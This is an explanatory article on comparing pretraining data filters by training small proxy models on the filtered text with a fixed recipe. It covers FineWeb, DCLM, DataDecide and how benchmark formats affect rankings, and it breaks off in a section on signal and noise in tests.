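# Judging data filters by training small models on the filtered text

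## Background: training text, filters and test scores

A data filter selects the documents that a language model learns from. Developers use quality filters to make the trained model more capable, and hazard filters to keep it from learning something dangerous, such as how to make a virus spread more easily. Neither effect is visible in the documents, so researchers train small models on the text that a filter keeps, hold everything else constant, and compare the models' scores on a set of tests.

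### From web pages to a filtered corpus

A language model takes a stretch of text and gives a probability for every possible next token, which is a word or a piece of one. It learns to do this during pretraining, the first stage of training, from a very large body of text called the pretraining corpus. Much of that text comes from the web, and many corpora start from Common Crawl, a public archive that has collected snapshots of websites since 2007. *The FineWeb Datasets* (Penedo, Kydlíček and colleagues, 2024) describes one such corpus, FineWeb, which has 15 trillion tokens drawn from 96 of those snapshots.

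Raw web text is full of menus, boilerplate and gibberish, and training on it can make a model worse. Removing too much also hurts the model, because pretraining usually passes over the corpus only once or a few times, and a severe filter may leave too little text to train on.

The simplest filters are rules. One FineWeb rule drops any document in which 12% or fewer of the lines end in punctuation. This rule alone removes about a tenth of the tokens. Rules like this can't filter pages by what they are about, so developers train a classifier, a small model that gives each document a score. The documents on the right side of a chosen threshold make up the filtered corpus. The threshold can be a fixed score or a share of the documents. *DataComp-LM* (Li, Fang and colleagues, 2024), for example, kept the top-scoring 10%.

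A classifier needs labelled examples, but people label slowly and a strong language model takes too much computing to run over trillions of tokens. Developers therefore usually have the strong model label a sample, then train a smaller model to imitate it. Penedo and colleagues did this for FineWeb-Edu, the educational part of their FineWeb corpus. They had Meta's Llama-3-70B-Instruct grade 460,000 random pages from 0 to 5 for educational value. They then fitted a linear regression to 410,000 of those grades and kept the other 50,000 for checking. The regression's input was a list of numbers that an existing small model produced for each page. Grading all of FineWeb this way took 6,000 hours of processor time on Nvidia's H100 chip. They kept pages with a rounded grade of 3 or more, which left 1.3 trillion tokens. Their prompt told Llama to concentrate on grade-school and middle-school knowledge,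 so that it would not favour highly technical pages, and the meaning of "educational" in FineWeb-Edu depends on that prompt and one model's response to it.

Hazard filters work similarly, often with a first pass that takes little compute. *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025) describes filters for removing text bearing on biological threats. A language model compiled a list of key terms from 24,453 documents on the subject. Documents with fewer than two of those terms, over 90% of the total, passed without further checks. A classifier trained on about 198,000 labelled documents could then examine the rest. The stricter pipeline omitted the classifier and discarded every document with two or more of the terms, 8.42% of the pretraining documents, because O'Brien and colleagues preferred losing some harmless biology text to letting hazardous text through.

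### Measuring a classifier against its labels

Suppose a hazard filter scores ten documents. Four are hazardous, with scores of 0.95, 0.90, 0.70 and 0.30. Six are harmless, with scores of 0.80, 0.60, 0.40, 0.20, 0.10 and 0.05. A threshold of 0.5 removes five documents, three of them hazardous and two harmless.

Precision is the share of removed documents that deserved removal, here 3/5 = 0.60. Recall is the share of hazardous documents that the filter caught, here 3/4 = 0.75. F1 combines the two as their harmonic mean:

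F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall) = 2 × 0.60 × 0.75 / 1.35 ≈ 0.67

Lowering the threshold to 0.25 catches the last hazardous document but also removes one more harmless document. Recall rises to 1, precision falls to 4/7 ≈ 0.57, and F1 rises to about 0.73. F1 gives precision and recall equal weight, which a developer has no reason to accept if they worry more about missing one hazardous document than about losing a hundred harmless ones.

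ROC-AUC evaluates the scores without choosing a threshold. It is the area under the curve that plots recall against the false positive rate (the share of harmless documents removed) at every possible threshold. It equals the probability that a randomly chosen hazardous document scores higher than a randomly chosen harmless one. The example has 4 × 6 = 24 pairs of one hazardous and one harmless document, and the hazardous document scores higher in 20 of them, so the ROC-AUC is 20/24 ≈ 0.83. Random scores would average 0.5, and a perfect ordering would give 1.

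Precision depends heavily on how common hazardous documents are. At a threshold of 0.5, the filter catches three-quarters of hazardous documents and removes a third of harmless ones. If only one document in a thousand were hazardous, as might be the case on the open web, those rates would give a precision of about 0.2%. A precision figure from a small, balanced sample can therefore be far too high for a whole corpus.

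All four numbers measure agreement with labels. The FineWeb-Edu classifier has an F1 of 82% on held-out pages when Llama's grades are treated as correct. This is good evidence that the classifier reproduces Llama's grades, but no evidence of what a model trained on the filtered pages will be able to do.

### Scoring the trained model

Tests of a trained model come in several formats, and the choice of format matters. *OLMES* (Gu, Tafjord and colleagues, 2024) illustrates two of them with a school science question about the main material of the Earth's core, with basalt, iron, magma and quartz as the options. In the multiple-choice format, the prompt lists the options beside the letters A to D, and the letter with the highest probability counts as the model's answer. In the cloze format, the prompt contains only the question. The evaluator appends each option in a separate run, and the option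 to which the model gives the highest probability counts as its answer. Longer options tend to get lower probabilities because they have more tokens, so evaluators usually correct for length, for instance by dividing the logarithm of the probability by the number of characters. The cloze format doesn't work for an option like "none of the above", which makes sense only next to the others.

In a free-response test, the model writes its own answer and a program or a grader compares it with a reference. This format is the closest to ordinary use, but also the hardest for a small model. Gu and colleagues note that such tasks tend to give little useful signal early in training.

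The chance level is the average score from random guessing, which is 25% with four options, 50% with two, and close to zero for most free-response questions. On a four-option test of 1,000 questions, random guessing scores between about 22% and 28% in 95% of attempts, so a score of 27% is weak evidence of any knowledge.

Small models often score at chance on multiple-choice tests mainly because they can't yet handle lettered options, rather than because they lack knowledge. Gu and colleagues compared 15 models on ARC-Challenge, a set of harder science questions. The weakest eight scored near chance with lettered options and above chance with cloze. One model with 7 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model) began to handle the lettered format only after about 400 billion tokens of training. Li and colleagues found the same pattern on MMLU, an exam-style test covering 57 subjects.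 Models of about 1 billion parameters stayed near chance (25%) when the evaluators scored letters, and rose above it when they scored whole answers. Strong models do better with lettered options. Llama 3 70B got 93.7% on ARC-Challenge with lettered options and 69.0% with cloze.

Choices like these can change which corpus ranks first. *How to Evaluate When You Don't Know How to Evaluate?* (Qian, Samuel and colleagues, 2026) used two defensible setups to score six Norwegian models of 2 billion parameters that differed only in their training text. The setups ordered 12 of the 15 possible pairs of models differently, which gives a Kendall's tau of −0.6, on a scale where 1 means the same order and −1 the exact reverse. One web corpus came first under one setup and last under the other. The setups differed in format, metric and how they averaged the tests, so the reversal can't be attributed to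 format alone.

Averaging across tests raises a problem of its own, because 50% is a decent score with four options and worthless with two. Centred accuracy puts tests on a common scale. With *a* for the accuracy and *c* for the chance level, both as fractions:

centred accuracy = (*a* − *c*) / (1 − *c*)

Centred accuracy rescales a test score so that guessing gives 0 and a perfect score gives 1. A model that scores 40% on a four-option test has a centred accuracy of (0.40 − 0.25) / 0.75 = 0.20. On a two-option test, it would need 60% to reach 0.20. Scores below chance are negative unless the evaluator sets them to zero, as Qian and colleagues do.

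Accuracy is a coarse measure. Suppose training on better text raises the probability of the right answer from 0.10 to 0.28 while some wrong answer stays at 0.30. The model has improved, but its accuracy on that question is still zero. Loss reflects such changes. It is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to the token that actually came next, averaged over all tokens in a text, so lower is better. Perplexity is *e* raised to the power of the loss (with natural logarithms). A model that always gives the true next token a probability of 0.25 has a loss of about 1.39 and a perplexity of 4, as if it were choosing among four equally likely tokens each time.

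Evaluators can also score a model by the probability it assigns to the correct test answers. Qian and colleagues compared such metrics by whether scores rose steadily during training, were clearly above chance and ranked the models consistently from one checkpoint to the next. For the models with 2 billion parameters, answer probability did better in 93% of its comparisons with other metrics, while accuracy did better in 6% of its own. Steady scores aren't necessarily valid, though, because a setup could do well on all three criteria while measuring a narrow skill, as Qian and colleagues concede.

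The choice of text used to measure loss also matters. In *Forecasting Downstream Performance of LLMs With Proxy Metrics*, Patel, Reddy and colleagues (2026) ranked 18 reasoning models by their loss on general web text and compared that order with the models' scores on six hard benchmarks. The average rank correlation was 0.36. Combinations of token-level measures, taken on worked solutions to the benchmark problems, reached 0.81. The 18 models came from different families and had different later training, so the 0.36 may understate how well loss ranks models that differ only in their corpus. It is still a good reason not to judge a filter by general loss alone.

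### Why small models

The standard estimate of what a training run costs is

compute ≈ 6 × *N* × *D*

where *N* is the number of parameters, *D* the number of training tokens, and the result a count of arithmetic operations. Magnusson, Tai and colleagues (2025), in *DataDecide*, credit it to work on scaling laws from 2020. The 6 comes from roughly two operations per parameter per token to make a prediction and four more to work out how to correct the parameters.

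The smallest runs in *DataComp-LM* train a model with 412 million parameters on 8.2 billion tokens, which takes 2.0 × 10¹⁹ operations, or 26 hours on one H100. A run with 6.9 billion parameters and 138 billion tokens takes 5.7 × 10²¹ operations, or 3,700 hours. The model is 17 times as large but takes more than 140 times as many hours, because larger models are also trained on more text. Llama 3 8B, a small model by commercial standards, was trained on 15 trillion tokens. By the same formula, that took 7.2 × 10²³ operations, 36,000 times as many as the smallest run.

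A filter is meant to produce a better or safer model, so the way to judge it is to measure a model trained on the filtered text. Reading the documents is a poor substitute, since Li and colleagues found that human judgements of quality had only limited value for picking out good training text. The most direct test would be to train the full-size model once for every candidate filter, but nobody can afford that for dozens of candidates. Developers instead train a small model, called the proxy model, on each filtered corpus. They use a fixed recipe, meaning that the architecture, training length and settings stay the same and only the text differs. The results guide the choice of filter for the large model, called the target model. Wang, Wu and colleagues (2025) report in *Can Small Training Runs Reliably Guide Data Curation?* that data teams at frontier AI companies routinely choose training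 text this way.

### Three meanings of "proxy"

The word "proxy" causes much confusion in this literature. A "proxy model" is a small model used in place of a large one, on the assumption that both would rank the candidate corpora in the same order.

Papers on hazard filters also use the term "proxy knowledge", which has nothing to do with model size. *The WMDP Benchmark* (Li, Pan and colleagues, 2024) is a public test of whether a model knows things useful for building weapons. Because publishing the dangerous facts would have helped attackers, the questions cover precursors, neighbours and components of those facts instead. A clearer name for this material is stand-in knowledge. A model that does badly on the test probably lacks the hazardous knowledge too, but one that does well isn't necessarily dangerous, since it may be unable to combine what it knows into a working plan.

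A "proxy metric" is a measurement that stands in for an ability. Patel and colleagues use the term for their token-level measures, and Magnusson and colleagues use it for the probability of the correct answer when used in place of accuracy. In a wider sense, every test score is a proxy. A multiple-choice score, for example, can fall because the model has lost knowledge or because it has become worse at handling lettered options.

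An experiment on a hazard filter can easily involve all three substitutions. For example, a researcher might train a 1-billion-parameter model on filtered text, test it on multiple-choice questions about harmless virology, and conclude from a low score that a far larger model trained on the same text could not help anyone make a weapon. Any one of the substitutions can be invalid even if the other two are valid.

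## Comparing filters with one fixed training recipe

A model's test scores depend on its size, architecture, training length and many smaller settings, as well as its training text. If a model trained on one filtered corpus beats a model trained on another, the difference may have nothing to do with the filters. DataComp-LM (Li et al., 2024) argues that papers about training text mostly used the same tests but different architectures, compute and settings, so it was often unclear which filters worked.

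A controlled comparison changes the filter and nothing else. Take a filter *F*, a pool of documents *P*, a fixed recipe *R* and a set of tests *T*:

score(*F*) = *T*(*R*(*F*(*P*)))

*F*(*P*) is the text that the filter keeps, *R* trains a model on that text, and *T* gives the model a score. The effect of filter A relative to filter B is score(A) − score(B). This difference reflects all the differences between the two filtered texts, including topics, style and repetition, so it doesn't show why one text is better. It also holds only for the pool, recipe and tests used.

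### From DataComp to DCLM

The method took its current form in DataComp, a 2023 benchmark for datasets of images paired with text. DataComp fixed the model and the training recipe and had participants compete by choosing the data, whereas most machine-learning competitions fix the dataset and let participants vary the model. The model was CLIP, which learns to match pictures with captions. DCLM applied DataComp's approach to language models.

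DCLM starts from a pool of 240 trillion tokens, which Li and colleagues extracted from 200 billion Common Crawl documents. They left out everything from 2023 onwards to keep out large amounts of text written by language models. Participants don't filter the whole pool. They choose one of five scales, and each scale comes with its own random subset:

| Scale | Parameters | Training tokens | Tokens in the pool | H100 hours per run |
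|---|---|---|---|---|
| 400M-1x | 412 million | 8.2 billion | 469 billion | 26 |
| 1B-1x | 1.4 billion | 28.8 billion | 1.64 trillion | 240 |
| 3B-1x | 2.8 billion | 55.9 billion | 3.18 trillion | 740 |
| 7B-1x | 6.9 billion | 138 billion | 7.85 trillion | 3,700 |
| 7B-2x | 6.9 billion | 276 billion | 15.7 trillion | 7,300 |

"1x" means 20 training tokens per parameter, which earlier research found to be close to optimal for a given amount of compute, and "2x" means 40. At every scale, the pool holds about 57 times as many tokens as the run needs. If participants could use the largest pool with the smallest model, they could keep only the best 0.05% of the text, and a filter that strict would leave far too little text to train a large model.

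In the filtering track, participants may use only documents from their pool. Their filters may rely on models trained on outside data, but participants may not add outside text, for instance by having a model "paraphrase" a page into something it has memorised. In the mixing track, they may add other sources, such as Wikipedia or their own web crawl. Neither track allows changes to the training or evaluation code. Participants may use test questions only for evaluation and for removing those questions from the training text.

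Li and colleagues score each model on 53 tests and focus on three numbers. The first is accuracy on MMLU, with five worked examples in the prompt. The second, CORE, is the average centred accuracy on 22 tests that give fairly steady results even for small models. These include school science, quiz questions, reading comprehension and HellaSwag, in which the model chooses the most sensible continuation of a short text. The third, EXTENDED, is the same average over all 53 tests.

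### What DCLM found about filters

Li and colleagues ran 416 baseline experiments, and some of the largest effects came from steps before any quality filter. At the 1B scale, two dedicated tools for extracting text from web pages gave CORE scores of 24.1 and 24.5, while Common Crawl's ready-made text files gave 20.7. That gap is wider than the gain from the best quality filter at the same scale. If two teams had used different extraction tools, the difference between their scores would mostly have reflected the tools rather than the filters.

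For the filters themselves, Li and colleagues started from their reproduction of RefinedWeb, a web corpus built with cleaning rules and the removal of duplicates. They then added one filter at a time and trained a 1B-scale model on each result:

| Filter | Text it keeps | CORE |
|---|---|---|
| None | Everything in the RefinedWeb reproduction | 27.5 |
| PageRank | The fifth of pages whose sites are most central in the web's network of links | 26.1 |
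| SemDedup | Pages left after thinning out groups with similar meaning | 27.1 |
| Classifier on BGE features | Pages that a linear classifier scores highly from a numerical summary of the text | 27.2 |
| AskLLM | Pages that a language model, when asked, rates as suitable for training | 28.6 |
| Perplexity | Pages that a small model trained on Wikipedia, books and papers predicts well | 29.0 |
| Top-k average logits | Pages whose actual words are often among that small model's likeliest choices | 29.2 |
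| fastText | Pages whose words resemble those of chosen good examples | 30.2 |

Three of the seven filters did worse than no filter. PageRank's result is the most surprising, since important sites seem likely to have good text. Li and colleagues trained a model on each fifth of the PageRank ordering, and all five scored lower (26.1 to 27.3) than a model trained on a random sample from the whole range (27.8). AskLLM runs a 7-billion-parameter model on every page, yet it did worse than fastText, a classifier that needs very little compute and looks at single words and pairs of neighbouring words.

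The smaller gaps in the table are less reliable. The random sample from the PageRank experiment is nearly the same kind of text as the unfiltered baseline, yet they scored 27.8 and 27.5. SemDedup and the BGE classifier scored 0.4 and 0.3 points below the baseline, so they may have done no harm. Li and colleagues acknowledge that they couldn't sufficiently explore the variation between repeated runs. FastText's 2.7-point lead over no filter is much more reliable.

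At the 7B-1x scale, whether a fastText filter helped depended on the positive examples used to train its classifier. The negatives were always random pages from the RefinedWeb reproduction, and the classifier always kept the top 10%. With Wikipedia articles as positives, the trained model scored 35.7 on CORE. With OpenWebText2, a collection of web pages that Reddit users had linked to, it scored 34.7. A mixture of those two with books, which approximates the examples used for GPT-3's filter, gave 37.5. The best score, 41.0, came from combining OpenHermes 2.5, a set of machine-written instructions and answers, with popular answers from the Reddit forum ExplainLikeImFive. A model trained with the same settings but no fastText filter scored 38.3, higher than with any of the three conventional choices of positives.

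The score also depended on the threshold. With the winning examples, CORE fell from 41.0 when the filter kept 10% of the documents to 39.8 at 15% and 38.7 at 20%. At 20%, the filter had lost nearly all of its advantage over the unfiltered text. Li and colleagues used the 10% version to build DCLM-Baseline, a corpus of 3.8 trillion tokens, or about 1.6% of the original pool.

With a fixed recipe, a corpus may win because it happens to suit the settings. Li and colleagues tested this at the 1B scale by training on three corpora under five combinations of learning rate (how far each training step moves the parameters) and weight decay (a constant pull on the parameters towards zero). Under all five, DCLM-Baseline scored highest on CORE, followed by RedPajama and then C4. Rankings also stayed largely the same when they changed the architecture, even to Mamba, which works quite differently from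 the usual Transformer. These results are reassuring for corpora as far apart as those three, but the ranking of closely matched filters could still change with the recipe.

Changing the training recipe alters the size of a filter's effect more than it alters the ranking of filters. At 7B-1x, with a low learning rate, the fastText filter raised CORE by 2.7 points and MMLU by 3.8. With a higher learning rate and less weight decay, it raised CORE by 4.4 points and MMLU by 12.8. Li and colleagues take this as a sign that better data and better settings contribute independently. That is defensible for CORE, but the filter's effect on MMLU more than tripled. The unfiltered models scored about 25% on MMLU, the chance level, under both settings, so the better settings raised MMLU scores only when the text was also better.

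The result of a comparison can also depend on the rest of the training text. In mixing experiments at the 1B scale, Li and colleagues replaced a third of the web text with Wikipedia, books, code, scientific papers and Stack Exchange answers. CORE rose by 2.2 points when the web text came from C4 but fell by 1.2 points when it came from DCLM-Baseline, a higher-quality corpus.

### FineWeb's protocol

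DCLM spread its runs over several model sizes, while Penedo and colleagues made all their FineWeb comparisons at one size and repeated them. Each model had 1.71 billion parameters and the Llama architecture, and for most filter comparisons it trained on about 28 billion tokens. They trained two models on every version of the data, each with a different random sample of the text and different random starting parameters, and compared their average scores. Two runs give only a rough idea of the noise, but they reduce the risk of choosing a filter because of one lucky run. In total, the team trained more than 70 models, using about 80,000 H100 hours.

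Penedo and colleagues chose eight tests, including MMLU, ARC and HellaSwag, based on how models of this size scored on them. Scores had to vary little between runs on different samples of the same corpus, rise steadily or almost steadily during training, and end up above chance. They cut the large tests to 1,000 questions so that they could test models repeatedly during training.

They also built the pipeline one step at a time, and each comparison started from the steps already accepted. This saves many runs, but it can miss a step that helps only when combined with a later one.

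### Deleted text that was better than the text they kept

The most instructive result concerns deduplication, the removal of repeated text. Successive snapshots of the web contain many of the same pages, and earlier work had linked removing duplicates to better models. Penedo and colleagues used a method called MinHash, which estimates how many five-word sequences two documents share. It gives each document 112 short fingerprints in 14 groups of eight, and treats two documents as duplicates if all eight fingerprints agree in at least one group. If *s* is the similarity of the two documents, any one fingerprint agrees with probability *s*, so

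probability of a match = 1 − (1 − *s*⁸)¹⁴

This comes to 56% for a similarity of 0.70, 77% for 0.75 and 98.8% for 0.85.

The FineWeb paper describes removing duplicates across all 96 snapshots together, working from newest to oldest. This removed up to 90% of the text in the oldest snapshots and left about 4 trillion tokens overall. Models trained on 350 billion of those tokens scored hardly better than models trained on text without deduplication, and far below models trained on RefinedWeb.

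To find out why, Penedo and colleagues split a single 2013 snapshot into the roughly 31 billion tokens their procedure had kept and the 460 billion it had deleted. They removed repeats within the deleted part, which left 171 billion tokens, and then trained a model on each part. The model trained on the deleted text did better. When they looked at the documents, they found that the kept text had more advertisements, more incoherent lists of keywords and worse formatting. A likely reason is that good pages stay online for years, so the procedure had deleted their 2013 copies as repeats of newer ones, while it kept junk that soon disappeared and had no newer copy.

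FineWeb switched to deduplicating each snapshot separately, which left 20 trillion tokens. Models trained on this text performed as well as those trained on RefinedWeb. Four gentler ways of removing the remaining duplicates across snapshots, by web address or by repeated lines, all made the models worse. Any count of duplicates would have favoured the original plan of deduplicating all snapshots together, and the harm became visible only after training models on the text.

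The episode also suggests that short training runs can miss problems caused by duplicate pages. Suppose that every page occurs 100 times in a corpus of 20 trillion tokens. A random sample of 28 billion tokens is 0.14% of the corpus, so it contains 0.14 copies of a given page on average, and the model will seldom train on the same page twice. The average rises to 1.75 copies in a sample of 350 billion tokens and 5 in a sample of a trillion. A problem that would be obvious in a full-length run may therefore be barely detectable in a 28-billion-token run, which is why Penedo and colleagues used 350 billion tokens for some of their deduplication tests.

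### Choosing rules and thresholds by training on the result

The failed plan left Penedo and colleagues with a good and a bad version of the same 2013 snapshot, so they computed more than 50 statistics on both and looked for those that differed. This gave them 16 candidate rules, each with a threshold, including the rule about lines that end in punctuation. They trained models for each candidate. The best of the rules they adopted gave an average accuracy of 42.85%, and the weakest candidate gave 42.03%, so the choice among them rested on small differences. Together, the three rules they adopted removed about 22% of the tokens and raised the average by about one point, which is firmer evidence than the ranking of the 16 candidates.

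C4's stricter punctuation rule gave the largest single improvement on HellaSwag, but Penedo and colleagues rejected it because it removed around 30% of all tokens. They used C4's other rules instead, which together performed better and removed about 7%. Training on 28 billion tokens from a corpus of trillions doesn't show the harm of deleting text, because plenty is left either way. A developer who needs trillions of tokens has to consider that loss separately.

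FineWeb-Edu's developers chose its threshold in a similar way. They made a version of the corpus for each of several minimum grades for educational value, trained a 1.71-billion-parameter model on 28 billion tokens of each version, and compared the scores. A minimum of 3 gave the best average and the best compromise between tests of knowledge and reasoning, where educational pages help, and tests such as HellaSwag, which depend more on ordinary text. Because this threshold was chosen using one set of tests, a developer with a different balance of tests might well choose another.

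A longer run of 350 billion tokens confirmed the benefit. Compared with FineWeb, FineWeb-Edu raised MMLU from 33% to 37% and ARC from 46% to 57%. The model trained on it also predicted research papers better, with perplexity falling from 12.2 to 10.2, but it predicted much of the rest of the web worse. Perplexity rose from 14.5 to 18.3 on general Common Crawl text and from 247 to 575 on a collection of tweets in African American English.

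### Two controlled comparisons that disagree

DCLM-Baseline and FineWeb-Edu are both products of this method, and the method has produced opposite verdicts on which is better. Li and colleagues trained 7B models on each and reported a large MMLU lead for their own corpus. Ben Allal, Lozhkov and colleagues (2025), in *SmolLM2*, describe the development of a small model at Hugging Face, the company that also made FineWeb-Edu. They trained 1.7-billion-parameter models on the two corpora under identical conditions, and FineWeb-Edu came out ahead on MMLU:

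| Runs | Parameters | Training tokens | MMLU scoring | FineWeb-Edu | DCLM-Baseline |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Li and colleagues | 6.9 billion | 138 billion | Letters | 26.3 | 38.3 |
| Li and colleagues | 6.9 billion | 276 billion | Letters | 37.3 | 50.8 |
| Ben Allal and colleagues | 1.7 billion | 350 billion | Whole answers (cloze) | 37.5 | 35.5 |

The results conflict only on exam-style tests. DCLM-Baseline also led on CORE at 7B, by 5.4 and 7.0 points, and CORE contains many tests of common sense and text completion. In the 1.7B runs it led on similar tests, with 62.3 against 60.1 on HellaSwag and 40.1 against 36.2 on CommonsenseQA. FineWeb-Edu won on MMLU, ARC and OpenBookQA, which are closer to school exams.

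A check by Li and colleagues points to the test format rather than model size, the more obvious explanation. Their evaluation software, LLM Foundry, scores answer letters, while Hugging Face's, LightEval, scores whole answers. Li and colleagues used both programs to score models they had already trained on MMLU, without worked examples in the prompt. Of the two 7B models trained on 276 billion tokens, the one trained on DCLM-Baseline led by close to 10 points with letter scoring, but the two were about level with whole-answer scoring. Since both programs scored the same models, neither model size nor training can account for the difference.

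A second clue is that the preferred corpus changed while the 1.7B model was being trained. Ben Allal and colleagues started with web text that was 60% FineWeb-Edu and 40% DCLM-Baseline. Somewhere between 6 and 8 trillion tokens, the model began to score above chance on questions with lettered options, which models of this size usually don't manage. They then repeated some data comparisons from that point and found that a larger share of DCLM-Baseline slightly improved the lettered MMLU score. For the next stage, they reversed the mixture to 40% FineWeb-Edu and 60% DCLM-Baseline. The model's size had not changed, but it had trained for longer and could now score above chance with lettered options.

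Model size and training length still matter because they determine which answer format is usable. Models of about 1 billion parameters usually can't answer by letter yet, so a team working at that size has to score whole answers. But scoring whole answers can fail to separate larger models. Gemma-7B, Llama3-8B and Mistral-7B all scored between 43% and 44% with LightEval, although their scores with letters ranged from 56% to 62%. The same test might therefore have missed a real difference between the two corpora in their apparent tie at 7B.

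The most plausible explanation is that DCLM-Baseline teaches models to handle lettered questions sooner. Its classifier learned from instructions and answers, so it probably kept more question-and-answer text. The 7B scores fit this explanation. The FineWeb-Edu model was almost at chance after 138 billion tokens and reached 37.3% after 276 billion, roughly what the DCLM-Baseline model scored after 138 billion. If so, much of the 12-to-13-point lead reflects skill with the format, and the difference in knowledge is much smaller, but nobody has shown this directly.

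Each team's comparison may also have slightly favoured its own dataset. Li and colleagues chose their 7B training settings using an early version of DCLM-Baseline, although CORE varied by only one point across the settings they tried. Penedo and colleagues chose FineWeb-Edu's threshold using LightEval and much the same tests that Ben Allal and colleagues later used. For a developer building a general-purpose model of 7 billion parameters or more, the lettered results and CORE both favour DCLM-Baseline, though the 1.7B runs are a good reason to doubt the size of its MMLU lead.

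### Comparisons in 2025 and 2026

Later teams have borrowed the design more or less whole. Garrod, Ince and colleagues (2026), in *Edu-QuRating*, wanted to know whether FineWeb-Edu, already an educational corpus, could be filtered further. They had GPT-4.1-mini compare pairs of documents on several criteria, then trained a smaller model to give each document scores that reproduced those choices. If *s*ᵢ and *s*ⱼ are the scores of two documents, the model's probability that the judge prefers document *j* is

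*p* = 1 / (1 + e^−(*s*ⱼ − *s*ᵢ))

Equal scores give 50%, and a lead of 2 points gives about 88%. The filter kept documents that scored above the median in all three of factual accuracy, engagement and teaching structure. About 16% of the 322 million documents passed.

The training recipe came from a published Hugging Face guide. It trains a 1-billion-parameter model on 45 billion tokens, which takes two days on eight H100s. In every run, the training data was 10% mathematics, 20% Python code and 70% web text, and only the web text changed. Across nine tests, the model trained with ordinary FineWeb-Edu averaged 38.1%, and the one trained with the filtered version averaged 39.0%. A sampling mistake also produced a version that was stricter about teaching structure and looser about the other two criteria. The model trained with that version averaged 39.6%, as did one trained with an equal mixture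 of it and DCLM text. Most of the improvement came from ARC and HellaSwag, and MMLU scores hardly changed.

Garrod and colleagues trained each model only once. They calculated error bars by resampling the test questions, which measures how much the scores depend on the questions but not how much they would vary between training runs. A gain of 0.9 to 1.5 points is promising on that evidence, but the further 0.6 points by which the accidental version beat the intended one is too small to count as a finding about teaching structure.

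The design has also spread from pretraining to fine-tuning, where developers train an existing model further on a much smaller set of examples. *DataPrep-Bench* (Liang, Cai and colleagues, 2026) uses it to judge methods that turn textbooks and other raw material into questions and answers. Every method gets the same sources in fields such as medicine, law and finance. The same base model is then trained on each method's output together with Dolly-15k, a shared set of general instructions, using the same training procedure. The control is trained on Dolly-15k alone. Models trained with the new material often did worse than the control, and the material must have been the cause because nothing else differed.

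Liang and colleagues also tested whether a score that takes little compute to calculate from the data could replace the training runs. For each of six fields, they assembled 8 to 14 datasets, fine-tuned models on every one, and measured how well various quality scores correlated with the results. Their own score, which measures how similar a dataset is to a good reference set from the same field, had the strongest correlation in four of the six fields. It was the only one to exceed 0.70 in mathematics, science and medicine. None of the scores worked reliably for finance or law. With only eight datasets, a correlation has to reach about 0.71 to be statistically significant, so even the strong results are tentative, and for now developers still have to train a model on a dataset to find out whether it helps.

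## Whether a ranking made on small models holds for large ones

Anyone who chooses a filter with small training runs assumes that if corpus A beats corpus B on small models, it will also beat B on the target model. A's lead can shrink or grow with model size and the choice will still be right, as long as B doesn't overtake A.

### DCLM's correlations over ten methods

Li and colleagues took ten ways of building a corpus and compared each method's score at the 7B-1x scale with its scores at three smaller scales. The correlation with the 7B scores was 0.838 for the 400M models, 0.956 for the 1B models and 0.982 for the 3B models. A 400M run takes about 0.35% of the compute of the 7B run, and a 3B run takes about 16%.

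Li and colleagues describe these as rank correlations, but the figures are Pearson's *r*, which measures how closely the points follow a straight line. With ten points, *r* can be high even when the top of the ranking is seriously wrong. For example, ten corpora might score 1 through 10 on small models and get the same scores on large models, except with the top four in reverse order. The correlation would still be 0.88, higher than the figure for the 400M models, but a developer who picked the small-scale winner would get the fourth-best corpus at large scale. If only the top two swapped places, the correlation would be 0.988.

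Ten points also leave a lot of uncertainty. By the standard approximation, the 95% confidence interval for a correlation of 0.838 runs from about 0.44 to 0.96. The interval for 0.982 starts at about 0.92, so the evidence for the 3B models is much stronger. But the 7B-1x run is small by commercial standards. Training Llama 3 8B took more than 100 times as much compute, and DCLM's correlations don't extend to that scale.

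### DataDecide: counting the wrong decisions

Magnusson and colleagues built DataDecide, a collection of 1,050 models, to measure how often experiments on small models identify the better corpus. Its 25 corpora include C4, FineWeb-Edu, DCLM-Baseline and a mixed corpus called Dolma. Others are variants of these, made by removing one source, changing the quality filter or its threshold, or blending two corpora. They trained models of 14 sizes on each corpus, from 4 million to 1 billion parameters, with three random seeds. The seed sets a model's starting parameters and the order of its training text. Every full run used 100 tokens per parameter, five times the compute-optimal ratio, because developers often train small models for longer to improve their performance.

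The 1-billion-parameter models were the targets. Their average scores over three seeds, on ten multiple-choice tests in cloze format, gave the ranking that the smaller models had to predict. Magnusson and colleagues then calculated

decision accuracy = pairs of corpora that small and large models rank in the same order / all pairs

Models with 150 million parameters reached about 80%. A run of that size takes roughly 2% of the target's compute, because compute grows with the square of model size when the ratio of tokens to parameters is fixed.

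Twenty-five corpora make 25 × 24 / 2 = 300 pairs, so a decision accuracy of 80% means about 60 wrong decisions. Random guessing would get about 150 wrong. An accuracy of 80% corresponds to a Kendall's tau of 0.6.

Decision accuracy weights all pairs of corpora equally, whether the two differ by a tenth of a point or by ten points. Most of the errors are probably in close pairs, where the wrong choice makes little difference. However, a team that already has a decent filter mostly compares close variants of it, and for those comparisons the accuracy is probably well below 80%.

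Some of the 60 errors may come from noise in the 1B results rather than from the small models. For some corpora, the standard deviation between 1B runs was as high as 2 points on most tests. With three runs per corpus, the difference between two such corpora has a standard error of about 1.6 points on a single test. If one corpus were truly better by 1 point, it would come out behind about 27% of the time. Averaging over ten tests reduces this noise but doesn't remove it, so even a forecast that ranked the corpora correctly would disagree with the measured ranking on some pairs.

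A ranking made at one size can't anticipate a crossover, in which a corpus that starts behind improves faster and overtakes. Scaling laws could in principle do this. Magnusson and colleagues trained models of several sizes on each corpus and fitted a curve for loss against compute *C*:

loss = *A* / *C*^α + *E*

A second, S-shaped curve turned the predicted loss into a predicted accuracy. None of the eight versions of this method that were tested led to better decisions than ranking at a single size for the same compute. The fitted trends crossed often, but it was hard to tell real crossovers from noise. Since ranking at a single size did so well, there can't have been many large crossovers between the small models and the 1B targets. This is weak evidence about targets of 70 billion parameters or more.

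### Tests that give no signal at small scale

How well small models predict the ranking depends heavily on the test. On ARC Easy, a set of simpler science questions, small models predicted the ranking of the corpora consistently well with a hundred-thousandth of the target model's compute. On BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions, only unfinished versions of the target models predicted the ranking to more than a trivial degree.

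Heineman, Hofmann and colleagues (2025), in *Signal and Noise*, explain such differences with two quantities:

signal = (highest score − lowest score) / mean score

noise = standard deviation of a model's score over its last few checkpoints / its mean score

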